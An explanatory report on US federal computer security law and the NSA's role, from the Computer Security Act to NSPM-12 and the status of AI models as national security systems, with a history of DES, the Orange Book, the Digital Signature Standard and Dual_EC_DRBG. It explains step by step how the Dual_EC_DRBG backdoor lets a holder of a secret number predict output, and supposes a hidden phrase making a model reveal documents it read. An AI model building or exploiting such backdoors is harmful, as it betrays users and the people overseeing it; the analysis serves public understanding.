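
Congress defined sensitive information as unclassified information that, if lost, misused, or accessed or modified without authorization, could harm "the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs" or the privacy that the Privacy Act protects. This definition was nearly as broad as Poindexter's. A medical record, a tax return or a file of benefit payments would probably have met both.

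The main difference was in the consequences of labelling information sensitive. An agency had to protect any system that held such information, but the label was not grounds for refusing a request for it. Under section 8, the Act did not authorise officials to withhold information that the Freedom of Information Act required them to release. Nor did it authorise them to restrict the use or sale of privately owned or public-domain information. The science committee had Lexis and Nexis in mind. Section 8 was still weaker than a ban, because although officials could not cite the Act as authority for controlling a database, they could still visit the company and ask questions, as officials had done at Mead Data Central.

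The Act excluded systems used for intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, weapons, and other direct military or intelligence missions, even if they held no classified information. Routine administrative systems remained under NBS standards, so the Act covered the Pentagon's payroll computers if they held only unclassified information.

Congress also excluded any system that its operator always protected under the rules for classified information. Some computers switched between classified and unclassified work, and the science committee did not want to impose a second, less strict set of rules on them.

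For everything else, NBS had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where NBS itself found them consistent with civilian needs. This reversed the relationship under NSDD-145. The Act also authorised NBS to coordinate closely with the NSA and other agencies to make civilian standards compatible with the rules for classified systems wherever feasible. That gave NBS a reason to follow the NSA's lead unless it had a good argument against it.

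The new Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board had a chairman and 12 other members. Four came from the computer and telecommunications industry, four were outside experts who did not work for equipment makers, and four were federal officials, at least one of them from the NSA. The board could identify problems and report them to the Commerce Secretary, OMB, the NSA director and Congress, but it could not block a standard.

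Each agency had six months to identify its systems containing sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each one. It had to send the plans to NBS and the NSA for "advice and comment", and OMB could reject them. Agencies also had to give regular security training to everyone who managed, used or operated their computers. The Congressional Budget Office assumed in its estimate that agencies would write about 10,000 plans, each taking one to two weeks, and give some training to about 3 million government and contractor employees.

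### Private networks and the NSA's remaining role

The Act set security requirements for private networks only where a company or another organisation processed information for the government. NBS could help businesses that asked. The science committee still expected federal standards to strongly influence private security, and wanted NBS to consider whether those standards would make it harder for American computer manufacturers to compete abroad. The NSA could still advise companies and evaluate their products, as it already did through the National Computer Security Center, a Defense Department centre that it ran.

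The NSA also kept several ways to influence civilian agencies. It wrote guidelines that NBS had to consider, and at least one of its officials sat on the advisory board. The security plans may have mattered more. The Act required every agency to send the NSA a description of how it would protect its sensitive systems, whereas under NSDD-145 the NSA director had needed the approval of an agency's head to examine its facilities. This was an odd result for a law meant to reduce the NSA's role, although it also let the government's best experts on foreign intrusion see the plans.

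### Too little money for NBS

The Budget Office expected NBS to need $4 million to $5 million a year for its new duties, including $2 million to $3 million for research. That was about 0.03 percent of the more than $15 billion the federal government had spent on computer equipment and services in 1986.

Even this small figure was based on the assumption that the NSA's computer security centre would assist NBS. The centre was already developing standards for secure computers, keeping a database of training courses and preparing lessons on tape and film. The House report gives no matching figure for the NSA's budget or staff, but it does show that NBS depended on the NSA, whose technical skills NBS could not match, as Kammer had conceded.

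Skilled people were also scarce. The Budget Office expected civilian agencies to need about 250 specialists to evaluate computer security and train other staff. Each would cost about $60,000 a year, and the centre estimated that training one took two to three years. NBS's entire estimated increase would have paid for 67 to 83 of these specialists, leaving nothing for research.

Congress did not guarantee NBS even the $4 million to $5 million. Staff of the science committee had planned a separate appropriation for computer security in the 1986 bill, to protect the bureau's other work, but the Act as signed contained none. NBS would have to get the money through the annual budget or take it from that other work. Kammer had suggested charging other agencies for the bureau's services, but its security work would then have depended on what those agencies were willing to pay for.

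Funding was still a problem in 2004. After a year-long review of the security division of NIST, as NBS had become, the advisory board, by then called the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board (2004), made the case for adequate funding in *The National Institute for Standards and Technology Computer Security Division*. FCW's *Budget puts squeeze on computer security research* (2004) reported that budget limits had forced NIST to hand the NSA a programme for certifying security products, which the two agencies had run jointly. The programme then became less valuable to civilian agencies. Giving up a joint programme for lack of money is fairly direct evidence that tight budgets held back NIST's security work, although some analysts told FCW that they saw no evidence of this.

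### Rollback, compromise or paper victory?

In law, the Act rolled back the power a president had given the NSA director over security standards for unclassified federal systems. Congress gave the final say to NBS and the Commerce Secretary, and a later president could not undo this with another directive. NIST (1991) told agencies in a bulletin that the Act, together with the classified directive that replaced NSDD-145 in 1990, had clarified the division of responsibilities between NIST and the NSA. The NSA's attempt in 1986 to delay the bill until Congress ran out of time also suggests that it expected to lose real authority.

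The science committee overstated the rollback when it wrote that the bill cancelled the directive's authority over "systems containing unclassified information". The Act never mentioned the directive, and Congress had excluded unclassified military and intelligence systems, among others, from NBS's standards.

The Act was also a compromise. The best evidence is Miller's letter, whose terms on the NSA's guidelines closely match the law Reagan signed eight months later. The administration accepted that Commerce could reject the NSA's advice, and Congress agreed that NBS must at least consider it. Defence and intelligence agencies had already won their main exemptions in the 1986 bill. Congress removed a power over civilian systems that the NSA had held for little more than three years, but left the agency's older responsibility for classified systems unchanged.

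Some critics say the Act was a victory only on paper. EPIC, the privacy group, argues that the NSA set out to undercut NIST's authority after the Act passed. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how to carry out the Act. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, then testified that the NSA appeared to retain "an influence the act was designed to diminish", though he allowed that the Commerce Secretary might still exercise strong control, whatever the memorandum's wording. But four years later, GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that national security and law enforcement concerns were driving significant NIST decisions on encryption standards.

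Some evidence also suggests that the Act did little to make computers safer, which is a separate question from whether it limited the NSA. GAO's *Governmentwide Planning Process Had Limited Impact* examined 22 security plans from ten civilian agencies, along with the reviews by NIST and the NSA, and found that the planning exercise had done little to strengthen security. Officials said it had only made managers more aware of the subject, and agencies lacked the information, guidance and resources to plan well. GAO's later *Computer Security* (1992) was more encouraging, reporting that the share of planned controls that agencies had put in place rose from 78 to 92 per cent in two years, although the agencies supplied these figures themselves.

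The Act gave NBS a legal right to reject the NSA's advice, which it had lacked under NSDD-145, so "paper victory" is too harsh a description of the Act as a whole. The criticism is much fairer for encryption, where NBS most needed the NSA's expertise and had the fewest people able to challenge it.

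## The legal category "national security system" and where an AI model falls

On 5 July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), formally the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems*. The NSA director remained National Manager and could still approve security standards and equipment, but only for "national security systems". The directive granted no authority over the security of any other system. From then on, the division of authority between the NSA and the civilian agencies depended on how the government defined "national security system".

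The public could not read the directive until April 1992, when the National Security Council released all but about two paragraphs of it to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group.

### How the definition became law

Bush's definition covered systems containing classified information and systems doing any of five kinds of military or intelligence work. He took the five from the Warner Amendment, a defence statute that the U.S. Code (2011) dates to December 1981. Congress had written the list to exempt certain Defense Department computers from civilian purchasing rules. The Computer Security Act then used much the same list to exempt systems from civilian standards.

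In 2002 Congress replaced the Computer Security Act with the Federal Information Security Management Act, but left Commerce in charge of standards for all federal systems except national security systems. Congress also told NIST to write guidelines for identifying national security systems, although NIST would not govern them. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) contains a checklist of six questions, developed with the Defense Department and the NSA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, still lists the checklist in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

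Congress rewrote the law in 2014 but left the definition essentially unchanged. It authorized the Department of Homeland Security to administer security across civilian agencies and issue binding directives, and in 2015 it added emergency directives. Both times, it excluded national security systems from the department's authority. OMB's only remaining functions for those systems were overseeing agencies' compliance with the law and reporting to Congress.

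Congress said much less about who should oversee national security systems. Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the head of an agency with such a system to follow standards issued "in accordance with law and as directed by the President". The president can therefore rearrange the CNSS (the interagency committee that sets rules for these systems) or change the National Manager's powers without a new statute. A 2022 law has since given the manager some statutory support by requiring intelligence agencies to carry out the manager's minimum security requirements, though it lets agency heads exempt particular systems.

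President Biden used this freedom in January 2022. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) let the National Manager issue emergency directives and, for less urgent risks, binding operational directives. Biden applied the memorandum to more systems than the statutory definition covers, including Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the organisation's mission.

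Each agency still decided which of its own systems belonged in the category. If the NSA disagreed, it could ask the agency's head to take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, but only for systems within those officials' jurisdictions. This offered little help with disputes at civilian agencies such as the Department of Agriculture. Barker's older guideline covered such cases by having the CNSS and OMB handle disputes over whether a system was critical to a military or intelligence mission.

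### The elements of the definition

Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines a national security system as a type of "information system", which the law defines elsewhere as a discrete set of information resources organised to collect, process, store or share information. A model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, are probably not such a system when they are only stored in a file. They become part of one when someone installs them on computers and connects users and data. This is an interpretation, since Congress did not write the definition with AI models in mind.

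An agency must use or operate the system, or a contractor or other organisation must do so on the agency's behalf. Who owns the machine doesn't matter. A system that passes this test is a national security system if it meets any one of six conditions:

- It involves intelligence activities, which Barker takes to mean everything that intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333.
- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security. These include intercepting foreign signals and securing the government's own sensitive communications.
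- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Barker counts weapons for attacking computer networks, so a model built into a military hacking tool would qualify.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, and is not for routine business such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management.
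- Its operator protects it at all times under the rules for classified information. Barker's checklist asks a simpler question, whether the system stores, processes or communicates classified information.

The exception for routine business limits only the fifth condition, so a payroll system that its operator always protects as classified, perhaps because it lists undercover officers, is still a national security system. An unclassified Pentagon payroll system is normally not one, but it could fall under the wider presidential category if its failure would have a debilitating impact on the department's mission.

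None of the conditions concerns how capable or dangerous a product is. A model that could break into every bank's computer systems would fall outside the category if no agency used it and no one ran it on an agency's behalf.

The definition also matters in procurement, because 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the Secretary of War exclude a supplier from defence purchases involving national security systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Department of War used this power against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal judge in California found the department had acted illegally, while an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different rule.

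### What NSPM-12 changed

On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), which rescinded NSD-42 and NSM-8. A week earlier he had signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. NSPM-12 kept the statutory definition of a national security system and the additional Defense and intelligence systems that Biden had included.

The largest change was to the committee. Under NSD-42 it had 21 voting members, including the Commerce, Treasury and Transportation departments, and an assistant secretary of defense chaired it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* reduced the membership to four: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA, each acting through a deputy or chief information officer. A member of the National Security Council staff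 now chairs it.

The Commerce Department lost its seat on the committee. The commerce secretary and the director of CISA may now only recommend representatives to advise the committee's four members. The CIA, the attorney general and several White House officials may do the same. OMB is the only civilian agency among the members. It also oversees civilian agencies' compliance with the rules for their national security systems, and the NSA may lend it staff for that work. The NSA also supplies the committee's permanent secretariat, as it did under NSD-42.

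There is a reasonable case for a smaller committee. Four members can agree on a directive faster than 21, and OMB can use its influence over budgets to make civilian agencies follow it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* gives another reason, that civilian agencies' national security systems should receive protection comparable to that of military and intelligence systems. But this does not explain why Commerce should lose its vote, since its NIST writes the standards the committee builds on.

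NSPM-12 also took some authority away from the NSA. Under Biden's memorandum, the National Manager could issue binding operational directives in coordination with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. NSPM-12 gave the power to issue ordinary directives to the committee and told it to decide which of the manager's existing ones to keep. The manager kept the power to issue emergency directives. Nextgov's *NSPM-12* (2026), a commentary by Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at Homeland Security who now works for a cloud vendor, describes the NSA as "now formally designated" National Manager, but the agency's director had held that role since 1984.

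The manager may issue an emergency directive in response to a substantial threat to the security of these systems, or to intelligence that an adversary has the ability and intent to target them. The directive can require the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating the affected system. It also covers systems that another organisation uses or operates for the agency.

*New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (National Law Review, 2026) concludes that an emergency directive can "flow directly" to a contractor without its consent. The practical warning is sound, but "directly" probably goes too far. NSPM-12 addresses the directive to the agency head, so a contractor's duty to obey would most likely come from its contract.

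The wording of the emergency power in NSPM-12 closely follows that of the power Congress gave Homeland Security. The Homeland Security statute, as it appears in the U.S. Code, also requires the least intrusive means possible, the shortest practicable duration, privacy protections and an annual report to Congress. Biden had ordered the NSA to adopt procedures covering several of these points. The NSPM-12 provision has no such list.

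NSPM-12 also weakened another safeguard. Under NSD-42, the National Manager could not examine another agency's facilities without the approval of that agency's head. NSPM-12 lets the manager examine national security systems for weaknesses after advising the agency's chief information officer, and does not require approval.

NIST's standards are now the explicit minimum for national security systems unless the committee "provides otherwise". The change is smaller than it may appear, because *CNSSI 1253* (2021), a committee instruction, already built on NIST's catalogue of security controls and took precedence wherever the two differed. The committee can still depart from NIST, and it has its own standard for commercial cryptography.

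### One model in four places

Suppose a company trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. A federal benefits office uses a copy to summarise disability claims, and the army installs another on a classified network. The company keeps the original weights on the servers where it is training the next version. The table shows who can impose security requirements under the laws and memoranda above.

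| Place | National security system? | Who sets binding security rules | Who can issue an emergency directive | Status of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | No | No agency | No agency | Settled |
| Benefits office | No | Commerce, OMB and Homeland Security | Homeland Security, through CISA | Settled |
| Classified military network | Yes | CNSS, with NIST standards as the default minimum | The NSA director, as National Manager | Settled |
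| Developer's own servers | Usually no | Usually no agency | Usually no agency | Legal interpretation |

The company runs the public chatbot for its own customers, so neither the NSA nor CISA can give it orders under these rules. NIST can publish standards that the company may adopt. The answer is less certain if a CIA analyst uses the chatbot for work, because the definition covers systems "used" by an agency as well as those it operates. The better interpretation is that the analyst's account and the agency's equipment may belong to a national security system, but one user does not make the entire public service part of it, since otherwise any employee of an intelligence agency could bring a commercial website under the CNSS by logging in.

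The benefits office's copy of the model is part of an ordinary federal information system, even if the company runs it under contract. The office must follow OMB's policies and the binding standards that Commerce issues, and CISA can order it to fix or disconnect the system in an emergency. The NSA can give technical help but cannot give orders. Personal medical records are sensitive, but sensitivity alone has not brought a system under the National Manager since NSD-42.

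The system on the classified network qualifies as a national security system, even if soldiers only use the model to draft letters, because the army always protects it under the rules for classified information. The Secretary of War is responsible for its security and must follow the committee's directives. In an emergency, the National Manager could require the department to disconnect the model or install a corrected version.

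It is less clear how much such an order could require of the company. The power covers "the operation of that NSS", which suggests the NSA could require changes to the army's copy of the model but could not make the company retrain the model for everyone else. This is an interpretation of the memorandum's text, and the government might claim broader power if the army's copy depended on updates from the company's computers.

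**The developer's own servers.** Training a product for general sale is ordinarily the company's own business, even when an intelligence agency plans to buy the product, so the servers probably fall outside the category. If the company set aside servers to adapt the model for that agency using classified data, those servers would almost certainly qualify. A training cluster shared between the agency's work and the company's is a much harder case, and the definition contains no rule for dividing it.

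According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, government lawyers in the Anthropic litigation conceded that the section 3252 designation would not stop a defence contractor with a general licence for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from using it to write software for a national security system. The relevant purchasing rule covers items bought "for inclusion in a covered system", so it separates the system from the tools used to build it. The concession does not decide how NSPM-12 applies to training servers, but it makes a broad interpretation of it harder to defend.

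The agencies have also advised developers. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), NIST's AI centre, CISA and others released ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside the user's intent during training and evaluation. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt these practices.

### Many copies of one model

The rules divide responsibility by system, but a serious flaw can be in the model itself. If an NSA analyst discovered a hidden phrase that makes the model reveal any document it has read, all four copies would have the flaw, because they share the same weights. The National Manager could order the army to disconnect its copy, and CISA could order the benefits office to do the same. Neither could use these powers to make the company fix the chatbot or the original, so the government would have to persuade the company or find another source of authority.

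Biden's memorandum required the two agencies to set up procedures for sharing directives immediately, and gave each seven days to report whether it would adopt the other's. NSPM-12 rescinded that memorandum and says that the National Manager "may partner and collaborate" with CISA and NIST. Officials would presumably still share news of a flaw this serious, but NSPM-12 does not give them a deadline.

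A definition based on use is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Barker's guideline allows a system to enter the category when a mission manager decides that it has become critical, and to leave when the mission ends. He warned agencies not to do this casually, because security requirements that change can be very hard to satisfy. A database usually has a fairly stable use, but staff can use the same AI assistant to book travel in the morning and work on targeting plans in the afternoon. Its operator has to decide in advance which rules it must meet.

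Agencies already have trouble listing these systems. Baidwan writes that many large agencies could honestly say only that they think they "have a handle on it". NSPM-12 requires every agency to update its inventory each year. It also directed the CNSS to set up a working group on how civilian agencies identify their systems. The inventory must count systems, so an agency would not have to record that six of them run the same model, although it could choose to.

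One remedy would be to classify the model itself as a national security system wherever it runs, so that an emergency directive could reach every copy, including the original. This would also give the NSA director power over the benefits office and the public chatbot because the army had bought the same product, a wider reach than even NSDD-145 gave. The current rules handle shared flaws badly partly because they limit the NSA so firmly, and this definition would remove much of that limit.

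## How the NSA shaped commercial products and civilian standards through technical advice

Outside national security systems, the NSA can usually only advise. NIST and private companies have still followed its advice on matters as basic as the length of a cipher's key, often without enough cryptographers of their own to judge it.

### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) publicly invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data. The NSA evaluated the few submitted and found none suitable. After a second invitation in August 1974, IBM submitted one of its ciphers at the NSA's suggestion, according to GAO's 1993 report on encryption. IBM then shortened the key on the NSA's advice and kept some of the design criteria secret at the NSA's request. NBS adopted the modified cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

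An attacker who knows how a cipher works can try every possible key, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as with 64 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find the right key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

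Because the design criteria were secret, some people also suspected that the cipher contained a "trapdoor", a hidden way for its creators to decrypt messages. NBS held a workshop on the question. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated in 1978 and concluded that the NSA had acted properly and that the key was more than adequate for commercial use.

The reason for the secrecy became public in the 1990s. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks at how the results differ. Patterns that appear more often than they would by chance reveal parts of the key. The technique broke several other ciphers easily, but against DES it needed about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages, far too many to be practical.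 In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. They had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because publishing the design criteria would have shown others how to attack weaker ciphers.

It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves for the strength of the tables. Coppersmith credited IBM's designers, but according to the NSA history, the agency helped. The agency knew of the attack and still let a resistant cipher become the civilian standard, which is evidence against the view that it always wanted civilian encryption to be weak. Its advice on the key supports that view, however, because trying every key was the one practical attack left and few organisations had more computing power than the NSA.

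NBS sometimes refused the NSA's advice. In 1985 the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products, and it planned to replace the cipher with a classified one under its own control. Two years later it recommended that NBS approve DES only for electronic financial transactions. It also offered to help chip makers produce plug-in replacements containing its own cryptography, but none were interested. After bankers complained to Congress, NBS reaffirmed DES in 1988 without the restriction. NBS had the support of an established market for DES, which it would not have when it wrote new standards.

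### The Orange Book ratings

The NSA had more lasting success with operating systems. In 1983 its computer security centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for its cover. The Orange Book sorted computer systems into seven security classes, and the Defense Department adopted a revised version as a standard in 1985.

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
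| D | None; the system failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and can control who else may use their files |
| C2 | The system also records what each individual user does |
| B1 | The system labels data, for example as secret, and enforces access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | The designers work from a formal model of the security rules and look for hidden channels through which data could leak |
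| B3 | The part that enforces security is small and simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Much the same functions as B3, with mathematical proof that the design follows the model |

Manufacturers could apply to the centre for a rating, though no law required them to, and the centre charged no fee. The company supplied design documents and its engineers' time. A government team then studied and tested the product, and the centre added it to a public list.

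Federal purchasing gave companies a reason to add security features to their products. In July 1987 the interagency committee set up under NSDD-145 told agencies to provide C2 protection within five years on shared computers whose users had different rights to see classified or sensitive information. This covered a large part of the federal market. The policy didn't require products to have a C2 rating, but a rating was the easiest way for a seller to prove that its product complied. Manufacturers added individual logins and audit records to ordinary products, so their private customers got these features too.

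The higher classes did much less well. Digital Equipment Corporation built a secure foundation for its VAX computers, aiming for an A1 rating, and tested it at customers' sites, but cancelled the product in 1990 before selling any. One problem was that the criteria reflected military needs. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued that businesses worried less about leaks to people without clearance than about fraud and error, which the labels required in the B classes did little to prevent.

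Evaluations were also slow, often taking two years or more. By then the manufacturer might be selling a new version that the rating did not cover. A rating could also apply only to a configuration that hardly anyone used. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a computer with no network connection.

By April 1994 the government was starting to share the work of evaluating products between agencies. The NSA described a programme in which NIST and its laboratories would evaluate some products and the NSA others, in a summary it supplied for the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994). The two agencies were also writing common criteria with Canada and European countries. In 1997 they formed a partnership under which private laboratories, accredited by NIST and paid by the manufacturers,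 tested products while government staff checked the results. The international Common Criteria then replaced the Orange Book.

Evaluations were still slow when private laboratories did them. One laboratory evaluated Windows NT 4.0, which went on sale in August 1996 and received a C2 security rating in late 1999, shortly before Windows 2000 replaced it. The NSA also kept its influence. It took over the partnership when NIST ran short of money, and from July 2002 agencies could buy security products for systems handling national security information only if the products had passed an approved evaluation.

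### The 1989 memorandum

In 1989, NIST agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of computer systems without evaluating the systems again. The commitment was one clause of a memorandum on how the two agencies would carry out the Computer Security Act. Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, signed the memorandum on 23 March, and Raymond Kammer, then acting director of NIST, signed it the next day. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints it in full.

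The Computer Security Act of 1987 required NIST to use the NSA's guidelines where NIST found them suitable. Under a 1989 memorandum between the two agencies, NIST also had to request the NSA's help on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques", including research. A Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three chosen by each agency, would review new security techniques for consistency with national security before NIST made them public.

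If NIST and the NSA could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the president. Under the memorandum, "no action shall be taken on such an issue until it is resolved". This rule applied equally to both agencies, but a deadlock favoured the NSA, because NIST needed an agreement to publish a standard and the NSA was sometimes content to have none.

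The procedure also bypassed the Act's rule that only the president, with notice to Congress, could disapprove a standard, because a dispute in the working group could end a project before there was a standard to disapprove. Socolar raised this in his testimony for GAO on 4 May 1989. NIST replied that the clause covered only techniques "to be developed", meaning proposed research, and gave the NSA no approval over standards. Socolar thought this still gave the NSA a significant role, because it could hold up a project that NIST considered justified, and Commerce might have to appeal to the president to proceed. He also noticed that the memorandum listed the research the NSA would do but had no such list for NIST.

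The agencies sent Congress a letter of clarification in December 1989, and the Commerce Secretary sent another in February 1990, but the text of the memorandum stayed the same. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the memorandum appeared "to cede to NSA much more authority" than the Act had granted or envisioned.

NSA officials who read a draft of the study disagreed, saying that some of the techniques NIST was considering could thwart intelligence and law enforcement work, and that NIST needed to understand this before it published anything. Clinton Brooks, who had written that the NSA "engineered" NSDD-145, argued that if the agency waited for NIST to propose a standard, the technology would already be "out". Nobody can withdraw a cipher after publishing it, so his argument justifies early consultation, but it does not explain why work should stop whenever the agencies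 disagreed or why Congress should not hear about it.

Officials at both agencies said nobody had ever used the Act's appeal procedure, and took this as a sign of a good working relationship. GAO found that neither agency had taken a working group dispute to the secretaries either. One would also expect no appeals if NIST usually gave way.

In at least one case, the NSA influenced a civilian standard by withholding technical help. In 1989 NIST asked the agency to help with a standard for generating DES keys that an attacker could not predict. The NSA disapproved and gave no help, and NIST dropped the project. According to a NIST memorandum, the NSA's chief concern was that the standard would improve private companies' security by helping them manage their keys better. The NSA offered to generate keys for federal agencies itself.

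EPIC, the privacy group, writes that the memorandum "purported to transfer back to NSA" the authority Congress had given to NIST. Two agencies cannot transfer statutory authority by agreement, and the Commerce Secretary still issued the standards. NIST's dependence on NSA had more to do with its limited resources than with the memorandum. Its appropriation for computer security rose from $1.0 million in fiscal year 1988 to $2.7 million in 1989, and its staff grew from 17 to an average of 36 or 37. But from 1990, payments from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, made up 30 to 40 per cent of the budget. A NIST representative told GAO that NIST could not develop or evaluate cryptographic algorithms for federal standards without help.

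### The Digital Signature Standard

A digital signature proves who sent an electronic document and that nobody has altered it. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Some public-key cryptography systems can also encrypt messages, or deliver a secret key so that two people who have never met can start an encrypted conversation.

NIST invited proposals for a public-key standard in 1982, when it was still NBS, but ended the project at the NSA's request. It tried again through the working group in May 1989. NIST's members wanted a single unclassified algorithm that could both sign and distribute keys, and they preferred RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had published in 1978. Seven months after NIST first asked for help, the NSA presented its own work, which excluded RSA. The agency then developed an algorithm that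 could sign documents but not encrypt them or distribute keys.

NIST proposed this algorithm as the Digital Signature Standard in August 1991. Critics immediately alleged that the NSA had dictated the choice. Lynn McNulty, NIST's associate director for computer security, answered that "NIST made the final choice", with technical assistance from the NSA and advice from others. NIST did make the formal decision, but "technical assistance" understated the role of the NSA, which had designed the algorithm.

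Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the advocacy group that also obtained Bush's 1990 directive, sued for the records. The memoranda NIST released showed that the people it had appointed to study the question had preferred RSA but abandoned their plan in favour of the NSA's technique. The NSA objected that the memoranda did not accurately reflect discussions at all levels, and said that NIST's management had agreed with it. This may well be right, but it would mean that the managers had sided with the NSA against their own appointees.

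NIST had another reason to avoid RSA, which was patented: it wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties. But the NSA's algorithm also raised patent problems, because Public Key Partners held rights to several patents that might have covered it. In June 1993 NIST proposed to settle by giving the company an exclusive licence, under which it could have collected royalties from commercial users until 2010. Most potential users objected, and the administration reopened the talks.

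NIST proposed no separate standard for distributing keys, and patents don't explain that either. GAO attributed the gap to the concerns of the NSA and the FBI, and NIST's 1991 notice listed the effects on national security and law enforcement among the factors it had considered. The NSA offered a technique for distributing keys in May 1990, but NIST turned it down because the algorithm could not run in software and the NSA would not make it public. NIST rejected the key-escrow design behind the later Clipper chip for the same reasons, until President Clinton ordered it to write a standard.

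The proposal had technical faults as well. Its 512-bit modulus, the large number on which its strength depended, was so short that a GAO witness questioned whether requiring agencies to use the standard would serve any practical purpose. NIST raised the maximum to 1,024 bits. Checking a signature also took longer than with RSA, a drawback for uses such as cheques, which a customer signs once but banks may verify many times. Negative comments outnumbered endorsements 90 to 13. IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed RSA, and companies expected that they would have to support one system for the government and another for everyone else.

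NIST won some changes. In a defence of the design, reproduced in the online digest PRIVACY Forum, the NSA said it had traditionally insisted on "centralized trusted centers" to reduce risk, but had modified the standard because NIST asked for a more decentralised approach. The Commerce Secretary approved the standard in May 1994. The algorithm proved sound with longer keys, and NIST approved it for new signatures until 2023. If the NSA wanted to protect its ability to intercept messages, it did so through what the standard left out.

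The NSA also corrected a mistake of its own in the Secure Hash Standard, a companion method it had designed for condensing a document before signing it. NSA researchers found what NIST called a "minor flaw", and NIST announced a correction in April 1994. The NSA did not explain the flaw publicly. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked on the original version but not on the corrected one.

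### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need a supply of random numbers. Most software starts with a small amount of real randomness, such as the timing of keystrokes, and uses a formula to expand it into a long stream of numbers. The software keeps a secret number, called the "state", and updates it at each step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later output, including keys.

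Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed, used two public constants, P and Q. Both are points on an elliptic curve, where a fixed rule defines how to add points. Adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, a demonstration of the attack, explains that this multiplication is easy, but that finding the number that connects the two points is very hard for someone who sees only the points.

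At each step the generator did two things:

1. It multiplied P by the current state. The horizontal coordinate of the resulting point became the new state, *s*.
2. It multiplied Q by *s*, took the horizontal coordinate of that point, removed 16 bits and gave out the rest as random numbers.

Suppose whoever chose the constants picked Q and a secret number *d*, then set P equal to *d* times Q. An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees one full output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. One of them gives the point *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P, and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper can check each guess against the next output and then predict the rest of the stream. Everyone else would have to find *d* from P and Q, which is the problem that nobody knows how to solve at this size.

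NIST published the generator in June 2006 as one of four that it recommended, using constants supplied by the NSA. Emails released later show that a NIST cryptographer had asked in October 2004 where one of the constants, Q, came from. A contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public.

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed at a conference that anyone who knew the number connecting the constants P and Q could predict the generator's output. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing that number. NIST kept the generator in the standard, along with an appendix on how users could create their own constants.

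Since the generator was also much slower than the alternatives, few engineers had a reason to choose it. But RSA Security, which sold the RSA algorithm, had made the generator the default in a widely used software toolkit in 2004, before NIST approved it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. The company denied ever intending to weaken its products.

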